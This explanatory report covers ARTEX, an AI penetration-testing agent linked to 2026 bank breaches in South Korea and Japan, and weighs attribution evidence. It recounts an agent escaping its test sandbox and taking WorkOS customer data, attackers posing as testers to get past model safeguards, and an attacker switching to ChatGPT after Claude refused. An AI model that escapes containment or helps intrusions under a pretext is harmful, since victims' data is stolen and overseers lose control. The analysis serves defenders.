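# The October 2026 report linking breaches at Japanese companies to ARTEX, the AI tool used against South Korean banks

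## The case in outline and the terms needed to follow it

ARTEX is a Chinese-made AI tool that tests the defences of computer systems by attacking them. On 19 October 2026 the Japanese security firm GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae (GMO) reported that ARTEX had been found on a server used to attack about 20 Japanese companies. The title of its short blog post, *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026), means roughly that AI was the source of many of the recent intrusions. The post drew attention because less than two weeks earlier the US security firm CrowdStrike had reported ARTEX in a series of breaches at South Korean banks. GMO inferred that the same method was now being used against Japan. Whether the same attacker was responsible in both countries is a separate question from whether any government was behind the attacks.

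The main events of 2026 ran as follows.

- Late September to early October: a hacker broke into several South Korean financial institutions, according to CrowdStrike findings relayed in The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, reported that Shinhan Bank alone counted about 25,000 affected customers.
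- 4 October: Bang (2026), in *신한 공격 추정 AI 해킹도구 아르텍스, 한국서 4개 발견*, named ARTEX as the suspected tool in the Shinhan attack.
- 7 October: CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) tied the tool to the Korean campaign.
- 8 October: ARTEX's developer took the code off GitHub, a site where programmers share software. On the same day Gonzalez (2026), in *Companies in Japan, South Korea hit by major cyberattacks*, put the two countries' troubles under one headline, eleven days before GMO published a technical link.
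- 14 October: GMO inferred from victims' logs that AI had probably carried out attacks on Japanese companies.
- 19 October: GMO reported ARTEX on the attack server, and six more servers aimed mostly at Japanese companies.
- 21 October: Microsoft blamed an attack on the software company ConnectWise on Storm-0940, its name for a hacking group that used ARTEX. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, described the group as aligned with the Chinese government.
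- 29 October: CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) added another group to the list of users.
- 13 November: the FBI issued a public alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026).
- 24 November: The New York Times reported a breach of unclassified data at the CIA and at least two other US spy agencies, possibly with ARTEX. Investigators suspected China but had not confirmed it, according to the reprint in The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026).
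- 4 December: US officials told the same newspaper that they were now quite confident that China-affiliated hackers had broken into the CIA's system, as relayed in Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026).

### Penetration testing, agents and models

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission, to find the weak points before a criminal does. A tester lists the machines that a company exposes to the internet, looks for known flaws in each, tries to exploit one and, if that works, sees what else it gives access to. An intruder does the same things in much the same order, but without a contract specifying which systems may be attacked.

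A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is software that gives a model, called the backend model, a goal, runs the command the model proposes, feeds back the result, and repeats this with little or no human direction between steps. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike compared the model to a car's engine and the software around it to the chassis and wheels. ARTEX is only the surrounding software and needs a separate model to run. The FBI lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the models that work with it.

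Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, appears in several of these attacks, and it too can run on other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), which relays another outlet's account of CrowdStrike's findings, quotes the firm as saying that the attacker used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 for some Claude Code sessions. A headline that mentions Claude Code therefore doesn't establish whether the attacker used Anthropic's model.

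A penetration-testing tool also works for attackers because it cannot check whether the operator has a contract to test the target. The operator enters a target and an objective, and the software starts. The backend model can hardly tell either, since a hired tester and a thief would make the same request to find a way into a bank's web server. Attackers know this and claim to be testers. According to the FBI, attackers who run ARTEX favour DeepSeek's Flash models partly for their price and partly because the models show no observable guardrails once the operator frames the task as penetration testing.

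Open-source release makes misuse even harder to prevent, because anyone can copy the program and alter it. *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* (Jeong, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the developer's side added a ban on unauthorised intrusion to the usage guidelines after news of the bank attacks broke. The Journal doubted that the ban would stop anyone. The ban also came late. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) found several people still distributing the tool in November, weeks after the original was no longer available.

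Attackers gain mostly speed and volume from these tools. Meyers told ABC News that the tools have found no new types of vulnerability and do what human hackers would do, but faster and against more targets. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), from Cisco Talos, the threat research group at the network company Cisco, adds that such tools lower the skill an attacker needs. However, ARTEX generates a lot of conspicuous network activity, which may set off alarms, though the FBI warns that the attack may be over before defenders can organise a response.

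### Four levels of attribution

Attribution means establishing who or what was behind an attack. It can involve identifying the tool, the attack server (the computer the attacker uses to run tools, store target lists and receive stolen data), the operator who ran the attack, or any sponsor who paid for or ordered it. Identifying one of these does not by itself identify the next.

Suppose burglars force the doors of two houses and leave marks from the same make of crowbar. Shops sold thousands of those crowbars, so the marks are weak evidence that the same people broke into both houses. Then police learn that a neighbour's camera filmed the same hired van outside both. This is stronger evidence, but a hire firm can rent one van to two customers in a week. Even if the police learn the driver's identity and nationality, they still won't know whether someone else paid for the job.

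ARTEX has become steadily more common. Researchers cited in The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) found 8,427 ARTEX control panels open to the internet between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 831 appeared before the developer withdrew the code on 8 October and 7,596 appeared afterwards. The figures are only a rough guide to scale. A panel that changed internet address is counted twice, panels behind firewalls are missed, and many of the panels belong to researchers and authorised testers. In late September, finding ARTEX in two attacks narrowed the possible sources to perhaps some hundreds of installations, but by late November it narrowed them very little.

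The server used in an attack does not reliably identify the operator. One operator may rent many servers, so attacks from different servers may have the same operator. GMO thinks that the attackers prepared a separate machine for each campaign. Several groups may also share the work of one intrusion, so two attacks from the same server may have different operators. *高度なサイバー攻撃キャンペーンにおけるAI悪用によるスケール化のインパクトと対策* (Sasaki, 2026) describes China-linked espionage campaigns of the past two or three years in which one party breaks in, another moves through the victim's network, and another obtains and runs the servers. Hayato Sasaki is a threat analyst at JPCERT/CC, a Japanese centre that coordinates responses to computer incidents.

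CrowdStrike found personal details that may point to a 26-year-old in Guangdong province as the operator, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). The firm could not confirm the link, according to Stanciuc's *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (2026). Even if the details are right, they would not show whether that person worked alone, for a buyer or for the state. Evidence about who sponsors one ARTEX user also does not show who sponsors another. Microsoft's judgement of Storm-0940 applies only to Storm-0940, and Cisco Talos counts both profit-seeking criminals and China-linked groups among the tool's users.

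Confidence can also differ between levels within one case. According to Inquisitr's account of the New York Times report of 4 December, officials were "quite confident" about who had entered the CIA's system, but the claim about ARTEX was qualified with "likely". Two days later, Constantin (2026) covered the same story under the headline *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, which omits "likely".

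### What each kind of evidence can show

Investigators usually start with the victim's forensic logs, which record when each request came, from which address, and which page or account it tried. Timing often reveals that a machine made the requests. The Hacker News mentions sign-in attempts exactly one second apart, and the FBI lists checks on cloud credentials that took less than a second each. Telling an AI agent from an ordinary script is harder, because scripts are fast and regular too. A better sign of an agent is a sequence of attempts that changes sensibly after each failure, though it isn't proof. The tool is also hard to identify from logs, because ARTEX runs on the attacker's server and leaves no copy on the victim's machine. On 14 October, GMO could judge from logs only that the attacker was probably AI. It named ARTEX five days later, after examining the infrastructure behind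 the attacks.

The logs also contain source IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines or networks on the internet. Public registers show which company holds an address and roughly where it is, but that address belongs only to the last machine the traffic passed through before reaching the target. An attacker can rent a server abroad, route traffic through a third country, or buy access to residential proxies, which relay traffic over ordinary households' connections. Jeong reported that the attacker in the Korean case used about 20 addresses in at least ten countries, including the United States, Japan and Germany. An address in China or Hong Kong, like one in Germany, therefore does not establish where the attacker is from.

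Addresses are more useful for linking attacks. If the same address appears in two victims' logs in the same week, both probably faced the same server or the same proxy service, which may have many customers. Such matches are useful only briefly. The Hacker News cites an analysis of modified ARTEX versions whose agents replaced blocked addresses within minutes. This makes lists of indicators of compromise less useful. These lists contain the addresses and file fingerprints that security firms publish so that others can check for the same attack.

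Some web servers in the Korean attacks carried a Chinese text string, quoted by Jeong, that reads as a name for ARTEX's control panel. A label like that comes with the software, so it isn't good evidence of the operator's language. About 80% of the exposed panels with a readable title had a Chinese interface, but The Hacker News notes that this reflects the version installed and may not match the operator's own language. Text the operator typed is better evidence of the language they work in, but it doesn't establish that they are in China, because many Chinese speakers live elsewhere.

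Files on the attack server itself are the richest source. Investigators sometimes get them because the attacker has left an open directory, a folder that anyone on the internet can read. Bot Mutiny reports that in the Korean case the folders held ARTEX configuration files, along with session histories and memory files from Claude Code. Such files can directly identify the tool and the backend model, and they preserve instructions that a victim never sees. However, a record of an attempted attack does not prove that the attack worked, so investigators have to match it against the victim's logs. A name in a file may also belong to a stolen account or to someone who merely shared the machine.

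Overlap between target lists connects a server to known victims but doesn't identify the server's operator. According to Bot Mutiny, the targets in the Korean attacker's records overlapped with institutions already in the news, and this was the basis for linking the two with high confidence. Any thief interested in Korean finance would list the country's largest banks, so a few famous names in common are weak evidence, but a long run of obscure ones attacked in the same days would be hard to attribute to chance.

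### Earlier intrusions run partly by AI agents

AI agents had carried out large parts of real intrusions before October 2026. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations, and attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Sasaki's summary, people chose the targets and approved moving deeper into each network, while Claude scouted, tested vulnerabilities, gathered passwords and wrote up the results.

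Sasaki also describes a Mexican case that Bloomberg reported in February 2026. An attacker posing as a penetration tester used Claude Code against government agencies, turned to ChatGPT when Claude refused, and reportedly took about 195 million tax and residents' records. Two of the organizations named as victims denied any damage.

In mid-2026 the security firm Hunt.io described a campaign against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan that used DeepSeek's model for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out commands. In its summary of the report, the security company Deepwatch attributes the campaign with high confidence to suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators.

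In all three cases the attackers used Anthropic's products, and in the 2025 campaign Anthropic could observe what they did with its model. The tool that investigators kept finding in October 2026 was a ready-made package, free to download and used by attackers with different motives. Its users could switch between companies' models, so no single AI company could see everything they did with it.

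## ARTEX: what the tool does, who built it and how it spread

Attackers have long used the same programs as professional penetration testers. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*, cites Cobalt Strike and Metasploit as older examples and thinks attackers adopted ARTEX much faster. A GitHub user called Autumn-27 published ARTEX on 26 July 2026, about two months before the South Korean bank breaches, and withdrew it about ten weeks later. According to gHale (2026), in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory*, the FBI says that attackers were using ARTEX in campaigns by August and that their targets included manufacturers and energy companies as well as banks and governments.

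### From an objective to a way in

According to Cisco Talos, the operator enters a target and an objective, a planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. ARTEX records the machines and weaknesses they find, along with their progress, in a shared graph of linked entries that later tasks can draw on.

Suppose the objective is to reach a retailer's customer database. One worker lists the retailer's internet-facing machines and records that one of them runs an outdated web program. The planner can then have another worker test whether a known flaw in that program gives access. If it does, that access becomes the starting point for more tasks, and if not, the planner can try a different machine.

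Vulnerability scanners have long automated the first part of this. A scanner runs fixed checks and lists its findings, and a person then decides which are worth trying. According to the South Korean firm Oasis Security, whose analysis Bang reported, tools like ARTEX differ in that they use the scan results to choose the next action and then call up a suitable tool for it.

Operators can choose among several companies' backend models and attach more tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other programs. Many intruders will want to add tools because ARTEX doesn't come with command-and-control software, which lets an attacker keep sending instructions to a machine after breaking into it. Cisco Talos found several ARTEX installations alongside such software and alongside GoPhish, a program for sending simulated phishing emails. Finding command-and-control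 software with ARTEX gives more reason to suspect that someone planned to stay in a victim's network than finding ARTEX alone, but it isn't proof, since hired testers use these programs too. Oasis Security saw similar combinations and warned that one server may have had different users at different times.

How much the operator does after launching ARTEX varies widely. Zorz relays Microsoft's finding that unnamed attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for passwords and keys that programmers had left in public code. In one case an agent went from searching to stealing data in five minutes, leaving hardly any time for a person to approve each step. But according to CrowdStrike, a human operator steered the agents at the important decisions when the China-linked group VAPOR PANDA used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations within eleven days. Finding ARTEX installed on an attack server therefore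 doesn't show how much of the attack ran without human direction.

One ARTEX intrusion was accidental. WorkOS, which supplies software to developers, confirmed on 6 November that a security researcher's agent had broken into one of its internal sales applications. The researcher was using ARTEX for benchmark tests, and according to WorkOS the agent escaped from its isolated test environment. It obtained customer data, which the researcher later deleted. WorkOS acknowledged failings in its own security and has since begun running ARTEX against its systems. Forensic logs may therefore be enough to establish that ARTEX broke into a system, but not that anyone intended it to.

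### What users could change

Because the source code was public, anyone who could program could alter ARTEX. According to Jeong, they could change the models it connects to, the agents' roles, the tools the agents use and the order of the work. An operator blocked by one AI company can switch to another company's model. Someone interested only in leaked passwords can limit the agents' roles to finding them. Honest users benefit too. A bank's own testers might prefer a model that runs on the bank's machines, so that no outside company receives a list of the bank's weak points.

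*원본 막아도 복제·변종 50개 확산…中 AI 해킹도구 '아르텍스' 한국어판까지 등장* (Choi, 2026) reports an analysis by ASEC, the research centre of the South Korean security company AhnLab. ASEC found that the makers of ARTEX variants had done more than change the name and the screens. With one variant, it found a file related to malware that can send commands to an infected machine, and signs that someone had exploited a flaw in an e-commerce platform. An open directory elsewhere held tools for attacking websites and many others for gaining administrator rights. ASEC believes that operators combine functions to suit the target and the stage of the attack. As of 21 October, however, nobody had confirmed a successful attack or a victim of any variant.

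Because ARTEX has variants, "the same tool" is a loose description. Two operators may both run ARTEX with different models and attachments, and a third may run nearly the same code under another name. Finding the same private modification on servers used against Korean and Japanese companies would link the attacks far more strongly than the use of ARTEX does, because far fewer people would have had that version.

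### The developer

According to Cox, the owner of the GitHub account Autumn-27 writes in Chinese and calls themselves the creator of ARTEX in a statement. Jeong relays a Wall Street Journal report that Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, developed ARTEX. Li and Autumn-27 are presumably the same person, but the identification rests on press reports. The passages of the statement quoted by Cox and in AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, give no real name.

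Jeong reports that in September 2026 ARTEX won a competition in China for AI agents that attack and defend computer systems, and that the win brought it attention. The win suggests that ARTEX performed well against rival agents under the organiser's conditions. People who follow Chinese security research could therefore easily have heard of ARTEX before the attacks on the Korean banks.

Jeong does not name the contest's organiser or an employer for Li. The reporting on the developer documents no link to a company, university or state body, but that doesn't rule one out. The organiser's name would be worth knowing because companies, universities and public bodies can all hold such contests, though winning a government-run contest would not make someone a government hacker.

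Autumn-27, the developer, is the source of both the stated purpose of ARTEX and the denial of any part in the attacks, and has an obvious interest in both. The stated purpose at least fits how some people, including WorkOS, use the program, but an outsider can't check the denial in that way.

Writing ARTEX is not evidence of taking part in the attacks, because anyone could download it without the developer's knowledge from 26 July until the code came down, and could still get it from the copies afterwards. Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, made a point to Lee about the Korean case that also applies to ARTEX. Lim warned against concluding from traces of a Chinese-language tool that China was behind the attacks, because people anywhere can download and modify some Chinese AI models that have relatively weak safeguards.

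CrowdStrike's lead to a 26-year-old in China concerns the tool's suspected user. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne mentions both this suspect and Autumn-27 but does not connect them. To implicate the developer, investigators would need more direct evidence, such as an unreleased version of ARTEX on the attack server or messages between the developer and the operator. The reporting on the developer mentions no such evidence.

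### First a ban, then closure

The developer's side first responded by banning unauthorised intrusion and information theft in the usage guidelines. Jeong takes this from the Journal's 6 October report, so the ban came before CrowdStrike published its findings.

On 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's report, Autumn-27 announced that the project would become closed source, with no more updates, public versions or maintenance support, citing misuse. They said they had written ARTEX to help companies and organisations test their security, opposed illegal use and bore no responsibility for unlawful conduct. Reuters found that the GitHub page was gone.

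It is less clear which attacks the denial covers. Reuters observed that Autumn-27 did not explicitly address the South Korean bank attacks. In the message that Cox quotes, Autumn-27 denies any association with recent cyberattacks by people misusing ARTEX and calls such use "entirely counter to my original intent". That would naturally include the bank attacks, but Autumn-27 speaks only in general terms and doesn't address any particular evidence about the Korean case.

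Closing the project stopped new versions from the original developer but left existing copies in circulation. GitHub users can copy someone else's project to their own account, and these copies, called forks, normally survive if they are public and the original disappears. Google's threat researchers, cited by Zorz, estimated that ARTEX had more than 12,000 forks by the time the project closed. They also found archived copies, translations and renamed versions still circulating. The closure may well have deterred a few casual users, but anyone who already had the code could keep running, changing and sharing it. Cisco Talos thinks the remaining forks and copies almost certainly helped different groups of attackers adopt ARTEX.

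### Copies and running installations

On 21 October, Choi reported in the South Korean newspaper Financial News that there were at least 50 copies and variants, based on the paper's own reporting and ASEC's analysis. Five were in Korean, and others were in Chinese, Japanese, Russian and French. This was the first public count of the copies after the closure to give some idea of their variety.

Fifty is a minimum, since it includes only the copies that the reporters and analysts had confirmed by then. Google's figure of 12,000 is probably so much higher because the two sides counted different things. Making a fork takes a moment, and many people never touch theirs again, whereas Choi's examples are programs that someone had translated, renamed or given new functions. Some of these came from ordinary security research or authorised testing, so a copy's existence doesn't show that its maker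 had bad intentions.

Choi reports a concern that Korean versions will make ARTEX easier for people in South Korea to use. The Korean versions also make the interface's language an even weaker clue to who is using the tool.

Oasis Security made an early count of running ARTEX installations visible on the internet. After signs of ARTEX turned up on infrastructure connected with the attacks on Korean banks, it searched the data that its threat-tracking platform had collected between 23 September and 3 October. It found 500 sightings, many of them repeats, at 359 separate internet addresses. About 93% of these addresses had at some point used ARTEX's default web service port.

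Bang reports that 236 of the addresses were in the United States, 53 in mainland China, 39 in Hong Kong, 12 in Singapore, five in Japan and four in South Korea, and adds that a server's location does not show where its operator is. The headline of Bang's article refers to the four in South Korea, but they are not evidence that someone attacked the banks from inside the country. A Korean company testing its own network, or a foreign attacker renting a Korean server, would also appear in the count as a South Korean address.

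Of the 359 addresses, 196 belonged to a single hosting network run by PEG TECH. One customer may have rented many machines there, or many unconnected customers may have chosen the same provider, so the number of servers is a poor guide to the number of operators.

A month later, on 5 November, Lake (2026) reported in *ARTEX* that Censys, a company that maps internet-connected devices, had detected 1,465 machines running exposed copies. That is about four times the Oasis figure, but the ratio is only a rough measure of growth because the two companies collected their data differently. The Hacker News reported 8,427 control panels, but this is a running total up to 24 November, so it isn't comparable with the other two figures. Attacks did not necessarily rise at the same rate as installations, since news coverage will have led some security researchers to install ARTEX to study it.

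Attackers could also use similar programs after ARTEX was closed. In early October, Oasis Security was already seeing about 1,000 servers connected with CyberStrikeAI, another AI penetration-testing tool, nearly three times as many as for ARTEX. Cisco Talos found more than 700 reachable installations of a third tool, PentAGI, and describes a fourth, Hephaestus, that an operator can control entirely through the messaging app Telegram. In November, the security company ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI after attackers abused it. The Hacker News reported in *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026) that independent forks of that program also remained available.

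Defenders who look only for ARTEX by name will miss its renamed copies as well as its competitors. On 1 December, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* that software built for security testing was still turning up in real intrusions. Amazon executives said that attackers could move quickly and blend in even where the tools left recognisable traces. ASEC had advised companies in October to check their defences at every stage of an attack, from first entry to later movement through the network, rather than concentrate on detecting ARTEX itself.

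## The South Korean bank breaches and the evidence of ARTEX

The breaches came to light on 30 September 2026. That afternoon Shinhan Bank, one of South Korea's largest, reported a leak of loan customers' data to the Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects banks. The agency sent staff from its IT and banking divisions to investigate, according to NewsTomato's *신한은행, 주민번호 등 고객정보 유출…금감원 현장조사* (2026). The same day Yegaram Savings Bank, a smaller lender, disclosed signs that an outsider had reached a server holding its customers' information. By 8 October the named victims also included KB Kookmin Bank, Hana Bank and BNK Busan Bank.

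Shinhan blocked outside addresses, shut down the affected services and promised to compensate customers in full for any losses, as Im (2026) reported in *신한은행, 2만5000명 정보 유출*. Nobody had publicly mentioned ARTEX yet.

### How the intruder reached the data

The intruder took Shinhan's data from a simple lookup service that loan solicitors, the outside agents who bring borrowers to a bank, use to check on applications. Choi and Seo (2026), in *개보위, 신한은행·예가람저축은행 해킹 사건 '중요사건' 지정*, report that data on 25,727 customers leaked through it. The records held names, phone numbers, annual incomes and calculated loan limits. They also included 66 resident registration numbers, South Korea's national identity numbers, and 97 linking identifiers, codes that let different companies recognise the same person.

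It is less clear how the intruder got past the service's checks. NewsTomato reported on 1 October that the intruder had bypassed authentication, but also mentioned credential stuffing as a possibility, in which an attacker tries account details stolen elsewhere until some work. Credential stuffing can succeed even if the login page works as designed, because people reuse passwords, whereas a bypass means that the service itself has a flaw.

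Choi Hyo-kyung (2026), in *"AI가 은행을 뚫었다?"*, points to another weakness such services can have. A service may check that a user has logged in without checking whether that user is entitled to see a particular customer's file. An intruder with one working login could then change the customer number in a request, receive the next person's file, and repeat this thousands of times. Choi does not say that this happened at Shinhan, though it would explain how a tool for looking up single applicants exposed data on more than 25,000 of them. An AI agent could help most with finding such a flaw, because an ordinary script can copy the files after that.

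Hana Bank reported that data on 89 customers had been exposed. According to Bot Mutiny, the intruder had compromised the bank's sales-support system. This system is probably the employees' mobile support system that Coker (2026) mentions in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* without naming the bank. The data exposed at Yegaram consisted of names, birth dates and contact details.

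KB Kookmin reported 119 affected customers, but accounts differ on what data was leaked. Bot Mutiny, relaying a report by the technology news site BleepingComputer, describes it as credit card information. According to Do Su-hwa (2026), in *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출*, the financial authorities said on 14 October that they had not confirmed any leak of card or account numbers that could lead directly to fraudulent payments. Both accounts can be right if the Kookmin data concerned card customers but did not include usable card numbers.

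The authorities had not found leaked passwords or one-time login codes, so customers were more at risk from scams than from direct theft. A fraudster who knows someone's income, loan limit and recent application can make a convincing call offering a cheaper loan. The Financial Services Commission, which sets financial policy, warned customers about such calls and messages on 6 October.

### From seven institutions to 37

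On 6 October, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) gave the first widely quoted totals of at least seven institutions and at least 68,000 people. Shinhan, with 25,727, and Yegaram, with an estimated 40,000, account for nearly all of the people. Adding the small numbers at KB Kookmin and Hana brings the count to just under 66,000, and the other 2,000 or so presumably belong to the remaining institutions. The total is not exact because Yegaram's figure was an estimate. Still, Yegaram, a savings bank, probably exposed more people than Shinhan, although Shinhan got most of the attention.

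The next few counts differ but may be compatible. In *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, Lee (2026) wrote on 8 October of at least five lenders. A day later, The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) gave at least nine banks. Lee's five are the lenders named in the article, and "at least" leaves room for others. The nine are banks that were targeted, so that count can include failed attempts. Lee's explainer of 7 October also covers attacks on Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank, which could account for the gap between seven and nine.

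By 14 October the Financial Services Commission had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 leaked records. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that the list had grown to include consumer lenders, electronic payment companies and cryptocurrency businesses. Some of the nine firms added since the previous week may have been breached earlier, possibly at the same time as Shinhan. According to Do, investigators were searching for further intrusions using internet addresses they had already tied to the attacker, and the authorities said the number of affected firms might rise.

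Insurers and investment firms followed in late October. Jeon (2026), in *'철옹성' 금융권 해킹 쇼크*, counted 20 affected firms on 29 October and described the incidents as surfacing in one part of the industry after another, about two weeks apart. A week later, Koo (2026), in *全 금융권 덮친 ‘해킹 쇼크’*, reported the latest available totals of 37 firms, more than 470,000 leaked records and about 1 billion won in stolen money.

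| Date of report | Institutions | People or records | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | At least 7 breached | At least 68,000 people | Smalley |
| 8 October | At least 5 lenders affected | No total | Lee |
| 9 October | At least 9 banks targeted | No total | The Straits Times |
| 14 October | 16 affected | About 100,000 records | Park, Do |
| 29 October | 20 affected | No total | Jeon |
| 5 November | 37 affected | More than 470,000 records | Koo |

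The later figures count records, and one person may appear in several, so 470,000 records need not mean 470,000 people.

The evidence also does not establish that all 37 firms were victims of ARTEX. The campaign that CrowdStrike described ran from late September to early October, while Koo's totals cover the whole run of break-ins across the financial sector. In mid-October the regulators were still investigating whether the incidents were connected, whether one attacker was responsible and whether AI had played a part. The stolen money is another reason for caution, because accounts of the first breaches describe only stolen data. The same thief may have started taking money, but other thieves could also have read the news and concluded that Korean financial firms were easy targets.

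### Thirty-three addresses, or 28, or about 20

Reports also differed on the number of internet addresses tied to the attacks. Smalley reported on 6 October that the financial authorities had found 33, in at least 12 countries or territories, including Japan, the United States, Thailand, Vietnam and Hong Kong. Jeong put the number at about 20 the next day, and Lee reported on 8 October that the police had identified 28.

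The three figures count addresses, not attackers, and do not form a sequence. The 33 came from the financial authorities and the 28 from the police, who may have been working from different victims' logs. Either could also have removed addresses that proved unrelated to the attacks. The figure of about 20 may have been older than the article that printed it.

According to the police, most of the 28 addresses served to hide where the attacker was connecting from. Choi Hyo-kyung reports that the South Korean security firm S2W found a mixture of rented foreign servers, commercial proxies and some addresses inside South Korea. Many had almost no history in international databases of malicious addresses, so a bank that relied on blocking known malicious addresses would have let much of this traffic in. S2W recommended watching for suspicious behaviour instead, such as a user looking up a long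 run of customer numbers in a short time.

### The name on the control panel

The first public evidence of ARTEX was the Chinese-language title of a page displayed by some of the web servers that the attacker used. Jeong prints the title as "ARTEX-自主渗透試控制台", which means roughly "ARTEX autonomous penetration-testing console". Bot Mutiny, again following BleepingComputer, traces the finding to Yonhap, South Korea's main news agency.

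The operator of ARTEX uses a control panel in a web browser, and anyone can see the panel's title if the server is open to the internet. An investigator can therefore connect to an address from a bank's logs and check whether the panel appears. If it does, the machine that sent requests to the bank was also running ARTEX, or at least software displaying its name. This is good evidence that the tool was used, but it doesn't prove that ARTEX sent those requests, because the operator could have run other programs on the same server.

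The string is much weaker evidence of who the attacker was, because it comes with the software. BleepingComputer noted at the time that the string did not link the attacks to any particular hacker. By 8 October, Financial News' *금융권 해킹 연루 AI 도구, 수백 대 서버서 포착* (2026) was reporting that observers had found ARTEX running on hundreds of servers around the world.

The string as Jeong gives it mixes simplified and traditional Chinese characters and leaves out a character from the usual term for penetration testing. Somebody probably mistyped it while preparing a Korean news story. If the servers did display it that way, it could indicate a modified copy, and investigators could look for the same mistake elsewhere.

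Officials' statements about the finding were more cautious than many headlines. On 6 October President Lee Jae Myung said that signs had emerged of AI agents in at least some of the attacks. But when the string first became public, neither Shinhan nor the financial authorities had confirmed that the attacker had used ARTEX against the bank. On 14 October, a week after CrowdStrike published much fuller evidence, the regulators still treated the use of AI as an open question.

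### What CrowdStrike found on the servers

CrowdStrike linked the attacks to a single internet address, according to Coker, and that address led the firm to the attacker's own files. This is compatible with the 33 addresses the authorities had found, because an attacker can send traffic through many proxies and still have one machine that appears in every intrusion.

The machine at that address hosted ARTEX and an open directory. The directory contained a text file for Claude Code with instructions in Chinese on how a language model should carry out penetration testing. Programmers commonly give Claude Code such files to avoid repeating instructions in every session.

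The same document contained the address of a second server, in Hong Kong, which CrowdStrike judged to be the attacker's main infrastructure. This server also had open directories, which contained ARTEX configuration files, Claude Code session histories and Claude memory files. Session histories record what the user typed and what the agent did in response, and memory files contain notes that the agent keeps for later sessions. From these files, CrowdStrike could see how the operator had set up ARTEX and what the operator was trying to do, whereas the page title had shown only that ARTEX was present on a server.

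ARTEX relied mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash as its backend model. The operator also used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6 for additional Claude Code sessions. In a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, CrowdStrike adds that the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller of access to language models. DeepSeek may then have seen the reseller's account but not the customer behind it. The reseller could be a useful lead for the police, since it might keep payment or login records.

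Coker writes that the attacker used Claude and asked it for help selling the data. But Bot Mutiny points out that CrowdStrike's wording does not establish which model answered in the remaining Claude Code sessions.

According to Coker, the attacker used ARTEX mostly to find vulnerabilities and to break into particular services at the victim organisations. CrowdStrike concluded that AI tools had allowed one attacker to carry out several intrusions in a short time. It is less clear how many of the steps the operator approved or corrected. Session histories could show this, but neither Coker's account nor Bot Mutiny's includes a count of the operator's interventions.

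In an interview with Moon (2026) for *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike went further, describing an attacker without much skill who got the necessary abilities from AI and entered through poorly protected side systems. The open directories fit this description, since a careful intruder would not leave a record of their work where anyone could read it. They are not conclusive, though, because skilled intruders can be careless with their own systems.

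CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, which gives it some interest in making AI-assisted hackers sound dangerous. But Meyers's criticism of the banks has independent support. The authorities reviewed 555 financial firms and found shortcomings at 130, including missing security patches, software that its makers no longer supported and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring, all of which attackers can exploit without advanced AI.

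### How strong is the link to the banks?

CrowdStrike linked the operator of an ARTEX server to the reported South Korean bank breaches with high confidence because the targets overlapped. The presence of Korean banks in the server's records does not prove that its operator committed those breaches, since security researchers also test banks and a second criminal might have attacked the same ones.

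The most obvious alternative explanation is a copycat, since anyone who followed the news after 1 October could have used ARTEX against Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana. But CrowdStrike dates the campaign from late September, and any records of attacks on these banks from before the first disclosures would be very hard to attribute to a copycat. The shared internet address also weakens this explanation because it connects the server to the attacks without relying on the list of names.

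It is even less likely that the operator was an authorised tester. CrowdStrike says the campaign resulted in stolen data, and the operator then looked for places to sell it, which no bank would hire a tester to do.

CrowdStrike's high confidence applies only to this link. The firm had moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money, and it said the total number of affected organisations was unconfirmed. It therefore did not determine how many of the seven institutions known at the time belonged to this campaign, and it could not have assessed the firms that became known later.

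### The résumé and the suspect in Guangdong

Lee reports that CrowdStrike based its judgement about the attacker's language on the choice of ARTEX, a Chinese tool, and on prompts written in Chinese. The prompts are much better evidence, since anyone could download ARTEX.

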